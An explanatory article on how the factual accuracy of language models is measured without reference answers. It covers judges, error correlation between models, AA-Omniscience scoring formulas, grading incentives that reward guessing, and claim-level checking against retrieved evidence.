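# Evaluating the factual accuracy of language models without reference answers

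## Reference answers and what can stand in for them

The factual accuracy of a language model is the degree to which its statements about the world are true. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text, and people now ask such programs about medicine, law, history and the news. Testers usually measure accuracy with a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring. They put the questions to the model and count how often its answers match the known ones. This method works only where somebody already has the answers, and nobody has them for many of the questions people ask. Researchers have therefore tried substitutes ranging from web searches to polls of other models.

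### Claims, references and labels

A claim is a single statement that is either true or false. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also require that a reader can check the claim without the rest of the answer, so "it is free" becomes a claim only after "it" is replaced with "calling an ambulance in Japan". Whether a sentence is true can also depend on the date, as when it names Alice as a company's chief executive, so their benchmark attaches a reference time to every claim. Truth can depend on place too. Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has different rules in different states. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) traced the wrong answers that nine models gave about Medicaid and found that between 33% and 59% matched only the rules of some other state, depending on how wide a set of rules Feng searched.

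A reference answer is an answer that testers have fixed in advance as correct and use to grade the model's answer. A label is a verdict of true or false on one answer or claim, from a trusted source outside the models under test, such as a specialist or an official record. Testers can use the same reference answer for every model that is asked the question, while a label applies only to the answer or claim that was judged.

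Models can also abstain, meaning they decline to answer. *AraDynFact* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Arabic, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last group includes an explicit "I don't know" and any reply that adds no facts to those in the question. Without that group, a model that declined to answer half the questions would look the same as one that answered half of them incorrectly.

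A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so testers often use a judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. The judge's task depends on whether it is given a reference. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes instructions for both cases. With a reference, the judge compares the two texts and rates how consistent the answer is with the reference, while without one it rates how truthful the answer is and has to supply the facts itself.

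Reference answers can also become outdated. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five popular benchmarks with the state of the world in July 2025 in *When Benchmarks Age*. Among the questions whose answers can change, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date. These percentages are approximate because the current answers came from an automated search, which reviewers found accurate about 90% of the time.

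### True of the world, or faithful to a document

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) distinguishes factual accuracy from faithfulness using the example of a user who supplies a document that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. If the model answers 1998, the answer is factually accurate because it is true of the world, but it is unfaithful to the document. Anyone who has the document can check whether an answer is faithful to it.

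A model that is good at keeping its answers within a supplied document can be poor at answering factual questions from memory, and vice versa. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the document test and 57.1% on the memory test, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6%. Claude therefore ranked above o3 on the first test and below it on the second. These rankings can be compared, but a model's two scores can't be, because the tests differ in difficulty.

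Some benchmarks use "hallucination" for output that conflicts with a model's training data or input, while others use it for wrong answers in general. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the first definition. Under it, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris held the Games in 2024. The answer is still false, but finding that out requires a source of truth outside the model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the broader definition and checks answers against the facts. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Other tests use different denominators, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

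### Why references run out

Reference answers can go out of date, most obviously in news. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) stays current by generating new questions from recent reports, but it leaves out questions whose answers change as events unfold. Such questions are common. Niwa and colleagues drew 85 questions from misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and classed 46% as having answers that can change.

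Some facts are private, so few outsiders can mark answers about them. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, tested 29 models on the details of his life, with himself as the authority. A company's internal records and a patient's history pose the same difficulty. Other facts are public in principle but scattered over hundreds of specialist articles. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked about perovskite solar cells, including medians and counts across many published devices. No reader could work these out by hand for a whole benchmark, and the team had reference answers only because it could compute them from a database of 45,441 device records.

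Long answers cost more to check. The responses that Niwa and colleagues studied contained 11.3 claims on average, and checking one claim from scratch cost about $7.50, so checking an average answer would cost roughly $85. Research reports written by AI agents take far more work to check, because one claim can take hours to verify and one report can contain hundreds of claims, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026).

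Some questions are too hard for the available experts to settle. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult questions with expert-written answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of them. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, more than a quarter, with the expertise they had. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid among these some claims whose truth the researchers already knew. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their score rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents disputed the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists ruled on the disputes. Experts seem to be much better at weighing evidence presented to them than at checking a claim from scratch, and a single unaided label from one expert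 is an unreliable standard for grading a model.

Other questions have no known answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof without being given the answer, but most questions about the world have no such checker.

### The substitutes, and where their information comes from

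What replaces a missing reference has to get its information about the world from somewhere, and it is worth asking where in each case.

Retrieved evidence is text that a search finds, so the information comes from whoever wrote the pages. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts a set of facts from documents found for the question and uses it in place of a reference answer. Huang and colleagues point out that a supporting source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Later events, such as an election or the solution of a problem, also bring information from outside. Nie and colleagues check whether their open questions have since received accepted solutions. Such answers come too late for anyone who needed them when they asked the question. An audit sample is a random subset of a model's outputs, checked for truth by people or against trusted records. It is small because checking is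 expensive, and its results can be no more reliable than the checks.

A judge without a reference or evidence can rely only on what it learned in training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded many models against the answers of a single model acting as judge. When the judge got a question wrong, it marked correct answers as wrong and accepted answers that repeated its mistake. The paper proposes calibrating each pairing of judge and model on ground-truth data, which in practice means an audit sample.

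Testers can also ask one model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers agree. If it usually places the Eiffel Tower in Paris but once places it in Rome, an example from Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*, the Rome answer is suspect. Repeating the question shows how consistent the model's answers are but adds no new information about the world. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that common techniques for detecting hallucinations mostly detect consistency. Comparing answers from different models draws on what all of them learned, which helps to the extent that they learned different things.

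Logical constraints carry no information about the world. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two opposite statements, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made an error that can be detected without doing the arithmetic, but a model that accepts only the false statement passes the check.

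### Three tasks that need different things

Evaluators may want to decide whether one answer is true, estimate a model's overall accuracy, or compare two systems. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and reports of success often leave unclear which task the method did well at.

In a study by Han and colleagues, six systems gave 4,530 answers to the solar-cell questions, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then graded the answers without the reference, using the passages and database results that the systems had retrieved. Its grades put overall accuracy at 20.8%, but it had rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about four to one, it rejected about 310 correct answers and accepted about 320 wrong ones, and the errors nearly cancelled. The judge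 was therefore unreliable on individual answers, and its estimate of overall accuracy was close only by luck. At the same two error rates, a system that was right 60% of the time would have scored about 44%.

Comparing systems requires a judge whose error rates are similar for all of them. A judge that accepts 10% of every system's wrong answers and never rejects a correct one would score a 60% system at 64% and a 70% system at 73%. Both scores are too high, but the order is right. If the error rates differ between systems, the order can be reversed. When Han and colleagues gave the smaller model Qwen3-14B only the question and the answer, it gave the top rank to a system that answered from memory alone. That system's true accuracy was 4.2%, the lowest of the six, but the judge had accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers.

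*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports agreement on single verdicts separately from agreement on the ranking of systems. It compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. On a scale where 1 means the same order, two judges reached 0.889, equivalent to about 2 of the 36 possible pairs being ordered differently from the human ranking. Another judge reached only 0.167, equivalent to about 15 pairs. The votes recorded what people preferred, so the result concerns popularity more than truth, but it shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of judge.

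### When two models are wrong together

Several substitutes use one model to check another, and they all depend on whether the models fail on the same questions. Error correlation measures this. In the invented example below, models X and Y answer ten multiple-choice questions, and a cross marks each wrong answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
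| Reference answer | B | D | A | C | C | A | D | B | A | C |
| Model X | B | D | A | C | C | A | B ✗ | D ✗ | C ✗ | A ✗ |
| Model Y | B | D | A | C | C | D ✗ | D | D ✗ | C ✗ | B ✗ |

Each model is wrong on four questions, so each has an accuracy of 60%. If their errors were unrelated, Y would be wrong on about 40% of the four questions that X misses, or 1.6 questions. In fact both are wrong on three, which is 1.4 more than unrelated errors would give. The largest possible overlap is four, which would be 2.4 more, so the error correlation is 1.4 divided by 2.4, or about 0.58. If Y had missed exactly the questions that X missed, the correlation would be 1, but both accuracies would still be 60%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how useful one model is as a check on the other.

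Questions 8, 9 and 10 are cases of co-failure, in which every model in the group is wrong. On questions 8 and 9, both models give the same wrong answer, which is a shared error. On question 10 their wrong answers differ, so a tester would at least notice the conflict. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) set out to correct this limitation. Shared errors are common in real tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

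A high correlation between models' errors does not by itself show what caused it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 models judge three sets of questions about how short sentences relate to one another. All 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 questions respectively, whereas far fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The models may have learned the same misconceptions, but some questions may also be harder for everyone, which alone can make errors fall on the same questions.

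Without the row of reference answers, the table shows only seven agreements and three disagreements. In two of the seven agreements, the agreed answer is wrong, and nothing in the models' answers distinguishes these two from the other five.

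## How hallucination rates are measured against reference answers

With the reference answers restored, a tester can immediately identify the two shared errors in that table and count all the others. The hallucination rate still depends on which questions the tester asks, what instructions the model gets about admitting ignorance, how the grader scores nearly correct answers, and which responses go into the denominator. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is a good example because the firm publishes its prompts, grading rules and formulas.

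### From a source text to a grade

The first version of AA-Omniscience, released in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to turn facts from authoritative sources, including official documentation, into questions with short, exact answers such as dates, names and numbers. The reference answers therefore come from the source texts.

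The agent then checked that each question had only one right answer. The question of which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It threw out questions it couldn't repair, such as how much copper a particular mine would produce at a given price. It also threw out questions about the source document itself, such as when the Python documentation was last edited.

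The team also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard for them. Only an expert in the field should know the answers. An error rate on such questions doesn't measure how often a model is wrong about ordinary requests, which are mostly easier.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version and those that had become too easy, corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

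The model under test gets each question without web search or other tools, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. It is told to give only the answer, and told that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly. It answers each question once. Individual answers can change between runs, but when Jackson and colleagues ran several models ten times each, the overall scores barely changed.

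A judge then gives each answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but less precise than the question asked for, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. On another question, a reply also counts as not attempted when the model first says that it doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment and then names two candidates, one of them right. A model can therefore offer a guess without being graded incorrect if it first says that it doesn't know, but it gets no credit if the guess is right.

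Benchmarks differ in how they grade partly correct answers. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, has no separate grade for them. *AraDynFact*, which borrows its grading from SimpleQA, counts them as incorrect. An incomplete answer would therefore add to the error count in *AraDynFact* but not in AA-Omniscience, regardless of the denominator used to calculate the rate.

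### One set of grades, several error rates

In the table below, c is the number of correct answers, p of partially correct ones, i of incorrect ones and a of abstentions. The table gives five measures for two invented models, each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Neither gives any partially correct answers.

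| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 60% | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience index | 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong share of all questions | i / (c + p + i + a) | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong share of attempted questions | i / (c + p + i) | 33% | 20% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 75% | 17% |

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Models A and B have the same score on this index. Their scores differ in every other row, and the size of the gap varies from row to row.

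To estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, a user needs the share of attempted questions that the model answered incorrectly, which is one in three for A and one in five for B. The hallucination rate is calculated only over the responses that were not correct, so A's rate of 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of its answers are false.

For the same reason, the hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 40 of the 50 questions it used to decline. It now has 80 right answers, 10 abstentions and the same 10 wrong answers as before. The wrong share of its attempts has fallen from 20% to 11%, but its hallucination rate has risen from 17% to 50% because the denominator includes 40 fewer abstentions.

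In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has both the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 79%, and the highest Net Score, at 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between the two figures implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Since 21 responses in 100 were not correct, and about 12 of those were wrong answers, the hallucination rate is roughly 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

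LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. An earlier table from Artificial Analysis shows that another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%. Small models hold few facts, and one that declines nearly every question it can't answer correctly will have a low hallucination rate but be of little use. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. It would also have an index of zero, and in November 2025 that index would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

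A fall in the hallucination rate is an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September on the first version of the benchmark, the rate was 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy had not fallen. The newer model was evidently declining to answer mainly where it would have been wrong. If it had declined more questions of every kind, it would also have given fewer correct answers.

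The rate is also less precise than accuracy because it is calculated from fewer questions, about 630 of the 3,000 for a model with 79% accuracy. If the questions are treated as a random sample of those the firm could have asked, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, compared with 1.5 points for accuracy. A gap of two or three points between the hallucination rates of two leading models may well be due to chance.

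### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the general result that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. They compare the models to students who fill in every blank on an exam.

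If a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will rank above one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly right or wrong, with no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that tuning models to do well on such tests trains them to give confident guesses when they are unsure.

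The result about scores is simple mathematics, but the claim that these scores are why models keep guessing is an inference, and it can't be the whole explanation. All the major developers faced much the same leaderboards in 2025, yet their models guessed at very different rates. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, or about 49 and 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had a hallucination rate of 26%. Developers can evidently train models to be cautious whatever the leaderboards reward, and some did so more than others.

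Changing the grading can affect whether a model expresses uncertainty about facts it has not learned, but it would not supply those facts. Kalai and colleagues show that models make some factual errors because certain facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

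The remedy in the paper is a penalty for wrong answers, tied to a stated level of confidence. The tester picks a threshold t, tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that answers with probability q of being right can then expect q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so the model gains by answering when it is confident enough and by abstaining when it isn't. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which seems to be a slip.)

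The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Models A and B tie under this penalty. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues mention as a possible revision, A would lead 45 to 35. With a penalty of 3 points, B would lead 10 to −30. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a medical user and a pub quiz team would reasonably choose different penalties.

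Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been given. The instructions in AA-Omniscience state that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but they don't specify how much worse.

Some scoring has changed since the paper appeared. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, the weighted average of several benchmarks by which it ranks models. Accuracy on the test now makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, the firm gives no credit for a task if the model's work contains any material hallucination. The pressure to guess is weaker than it was in 2025, but it remains because 10% of the Intelligence Index still comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version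 of Humanity's Last Exam on which declining a question earns the same score as getting it wrong.

The 5% component can also lower a model's Intelligence Index score when the model answers one more question correctly and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model has roughly Fable's results, with 79 answers right, 12 wrong, and 9 declined or partly right. Accuracy contributes 7.9 points to the index and the non-hallucination rate about 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If the model then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, accuracy contributes 8.0 points, but the hallucination rate rises from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20, so the non-hallucination rate contributes only 2.0 and the total falls to 10.00. The Net Score doesn't have this problem, since every additional correct answer raises it.

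### Faults in the references and the grading

All these figures depend on the reference answers being correct. Suppose 2 in every 100 reference answers are wrong, and a model graded as 79 right and 12 wrong gave the true answer to both of those questions. The grader marked both answers incorrect, so the real count is 81 right and 10 wrong, and the hallucination rate should have been 53%, not 57%.

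Wrong reference answers distort measured error rates slightly, but the distortion grows as models get better. If two of 100 reference answers are wrong and a model scores 95%, correct answers marked wrong on those two questions make up 40% of its five apparent errors. At that level, a further gain on the benchmark may mean only that the model has learned to repeat the test's mistakes.

A wrong reference can also make models appear to share an error. Every model that knows the true answer will give it, and the grader will mark them all wrong. Anyone counting shared errors should therefore first recheck the questions on which many strong models agree with each other but not with the reference.

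Benchmark makers do go back and repair their reference answers. HLE-Diamond, for example, is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers produced with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis switched to it in October 2026. In 2025, Google researchers produced SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, by removing duplicates and reconciling incorrect reference answers.

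Marking against a true reference answer can still be unfair if the question has more than one right answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobiles. The ambiguity is less obvious in official figures. The income limit for Medicaid depends on the state, the date, the group of people concerned, and whether the stated figure includes a standard allowance of five percentage points. Feng therefore ties each reference value to all four. If a question leaves one of them out, a model can be marked wrong for giving a figure that is correct under another reading.

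The instructions that Jackson and colleagues gave their grader are not entirely consistent. They accept "100.2 million" where the reference is 100 million, but treat "28.1 million" as only partly correct where the reference is 28. They require numbers to be right to the last significant figure, but accept a height of 1.75 metres for someone who is 1.73. They mark the software version "1.5" as incorrect where the reference is "1.5.0", even though the accompanying note calls the answer correct but incomplete. A partial grade would have kept that answer out of the numerator of the hallucination rate.

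The team chose its grader by checking several candidates against human grading, and Artificial Analysis has since changed it more than once. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched AA-Omniscience and two other tests to a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, generally upwards, which the firm attributed to more reliable grading. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, evidently with no change in the model itself. The firm updated a fourth benchmark at the same time, so the new grader may not account for all of these changes.

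The dependence on one company's models is another weakness. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues concede that the questions' wording may suit models from the same family. They propose using several models for this work in future.

Finally, a benchmark's questions and answers can leak into a model's training text, and the model may then recall the answers without knowing much else about the subject. *AraDynFact* addresses this by generating new questions from Arabic Wikipedia. It produced about 340,000, used some 13,000 of them, and can produce more at any time.

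Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points, and the correlation was 0.991. Developers had hardly had time to train on the newly published questions, so this result mostly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a future model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, the likely explanation will be that the public questions leaked into its training data.

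### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A reference answer can show that an answer is wrong without showing where the error came from. Testers often want to know the source too, because a model that confuses one state with another needs a different repair from one with outdated information. The obvious method is to search other official records for a match to the wrong answer. Feng traced the Medicaid errors in *GT-FENG* this way, and the steps explain why the result depended so much on which records Feng searched.

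Feng asked the nine models about the income limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in every state and the District of Columbia. Each model answered each question twice, and the main analysis kept only the answers that were the same both times. This left 981 wrong answers. Feng first compared them with the current limits in other states and found that 575, or 58.6%, matched at least one. On that evidence, most of the errors look like confusion between states.

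Feng then added more records about the state in the question: its limits in earlier years, other figures from its own files, and some federal reference values. With these included, 325 of the wrong answers, or 33.1%, matched only other states. Another 250 matched both another state and one of the added records. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 put Oklahoma's limit for parents at 41% of the federal poverty level. This is wrong for Oklahoma in July 2025, the date in the question, but it matches Iowa's current limit and two earlier Oklahoma figures. A tester with only the current limits would conclude that the model had confused two states, while one with only Oklahoma's history would conclude that its information was old.

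Some of this drop was inevitable, because any number is more likely to match something in a longer list. To measure this effect, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share fell by about 15 points with the shuffled answers, compared with 25.5 with the real ones. The length of the list alone can't explain the remaining 10.3 points, which indicate that wrong answers about a state tend to resemble that state's own records. Four of the nine models account for most of this 10.3-point difference.

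The share can also move the other way. In a test of French tax law, Feng counted the wrong answers given from memory that matched only the law at another date. They made up 3.1% of the models' wrong answers when Feng used a short list of dates, and 32.6% when the list included every version of the relevant articles. The figure fell to 21.4% when Feng added the other amounts in the version that applied.

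Feng also ran a check in which the source of the error was known. Each prompt to seven of the models included a state's own limit from 2018, and the models usually repeated it. When the list held only other states' current limits, about half of these answers matched nothing on it, and the method wrongly attributed the other half to other states.

None of this changes which answers are wrong, so accuracy and hallucination rates stay the same however long the list is. But it does make it harder to tell where a shared error came from. If two models both give 41% for Oklahoma, one may have picked up Iowa's figure and the other an old Oklahoma figure. Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions give almost no evidence of their source. When Feng turned the Medicaid questions into yes-or-no questions, all 910 of the consistent wrong answers matched more than one possible source, usually dozens.

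## Checking claims against retrieved evidence or with a model judge

Grading against a reference answer works well when the answer is a date or a number. But a biography runs to several paragraphs, and no tester could write down every correct version in advance. Testers therefore split long answers into claims and check each one against documents found by a search. The score depends on which documents the search returns and how well the judge reads them.

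### Scoring a short biography

Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie and it replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She and Pierre Curie discovered radium. They spent their honeymoon cycling. In 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Physics."

A language model first splits the reply into claims. The opening sentence contains two, since the city could be right and the year wrong. In the third sentence, the model also replaces "they" with "Marie and Pierre Curie", because a search using the original wording would return results about other people's honeymoons.

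A search then retrieves documents, and a judge decides whether they support each claim, contradict it, or do neither. Suppose the search finds one encyclopedia article, which covers Curie's career but not her honeymoon.

| Claim | Verdict from the article | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported | Yes |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported | Yes |
| Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium | Supported | Yes |
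| Marie and Pierre Curie spent their honeymoon cycling | Not supported | Yes |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 | Contradicted (it was Chemistry) | No |

Precision is the share of claims that the documents support, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. But 4 of the 5 claims, or 80%, are true. The difference comes from the claim about the honeymoon, which is true but missing from the article.

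A reply can have perfect precision and still be useless. When Monperrus asked models about his own life, one replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepted this as correct, but it contained no biographical information. Recall captures such omissions by measuring the share of the documents' important facts that the reply covers. Suppose the article yields four such facts: Curie's birth in 1867, the discovery of radium, her share of the 1903 physics prize and her 1911 chemistry prize. The reply covers the first two, so recall is 50%.

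*Beyond Precision* also gives more weight to the facts that matter most. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. Each rating r is rescaled to (r − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and the fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two results. If the two ratings have equal weight, a birth year rated 3 on both has an importance of 0.5, and the other three facts, if rated 5 on both, each have an importance of 1. Weighted recall is then 1.5/3.5, or 43%, which is lower than the unweighted recall because the reply included the minor fact and left out two major ones.

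### Missing and false documents

The method became popular with FActScore, a 2023 test that checked the claims in biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE used Google searches instead, so it could check claims on other subjects. It runs five searches per claim but uses only the short snippets in the search results. SAFE can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippets leave out.

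SAFE's creators also approximated recall by comparing the number of supported claims with a target, which they set at the median number of claims that a group of models produced. If all the models began to write longer answers, the target would rise even though the facts had not changed. Taking the important facts from documents avoids this problem, but then an answer can't be penalized for omitting a fact that the search missed.

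Missing documents can make precision very low. In *Beyond Precision*, six models wrote biographies with precision between 6% and 14%. For every model, the largest group of claims was neither supported nor contradicted by the documents, so these scores don't mean that nine claims in ten were false. The search was for documents about the question as a whole, not about each claim. The models also made around three claims for every reference fact, so many true details probably had nothing in the documents to match.

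Reporting contradicted and unsupported claims separately is therefore more informative. In the Curie example, the article contradicts 20% of the claims and doesn't support another 20%. If the article is reliable and the judge's labels are correct, the true error rate is between 20% and 40%. Reporting only the combined 40% would count every unsupported claim as false.

False documents cause the opposite error. If the search had found a web page with the false claim that Curie won the physics prize in 1911, the judge might have marked the claim as supported. Searching can't fix this when the model under test also uses the web, because its mistake may have come from the same page.

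### HalluHard and citations that don't hold up

Making the model name its sources can reduce the number of missing documents. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three replies.

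The judge looks for the cited source and reads its text, including PDFs. It searches up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence, and then works from about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model wrote. Checking only that the source exists would have missed one failed claim, which cited the SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that stay the same over time.

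Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate in the February 2026 results, at 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The averages combine rates with different denominators. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of replies that contain at least one invented package or function, or a similar error. Opus 4.5 with search scored about 29% in both medicine and programming, but the two figures measure different things.

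Web search did more to stop models inventing sources than to stop them misreporting real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% when it could search. The share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

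These rates don't measure falsehood directly. A true claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper for it, and a false claim can pass if a real source contains the same error. Fan and colleagues exclude outdated and skewed information from their definition of hallucination. They also had to leave out Google's Gemini models with web search because the judge couldn't open the links these models returned.

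To check the judge, two postgraduate students assessed just over 120 claims from 10 replies to research questions, which took around ten hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The judge agreed with their joint verdicts on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. With so few claims, the margin of error on the judge's score is about 6 points either way, and the check doesn't cover law or medicine.

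HalluHard's judge checks five randomly chosen claims from each reply, which stops long replies from dominating the score. But HalluHard doesn't measure recall, so a model could still do well by making only safe claims.

### Error rates on ordinary prompts

HalluHard, like AA-Omniscience, uses questions about obscure subjects by design. Developers estimate error rates on everyday requests with prompts that resemble real use. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to mirror ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader with web access to check the answers.

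| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The share of responses with a mistake is higher than the share of claims that are wrong, because a response contains many claims. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and every response contains ten, up to 8% of responses contain a mistake. Users who read the whole response will care more about how often responses contain a mistake.

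GPT-5.2 Thinking has an error rate of 0.8% on OpenAI's test and 38.2% on HalluHard, even with web search. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's prompts resemble everyday requests, while HalluHard's require specialist detail. HalluHard also counts true claims with bad citations as errors.

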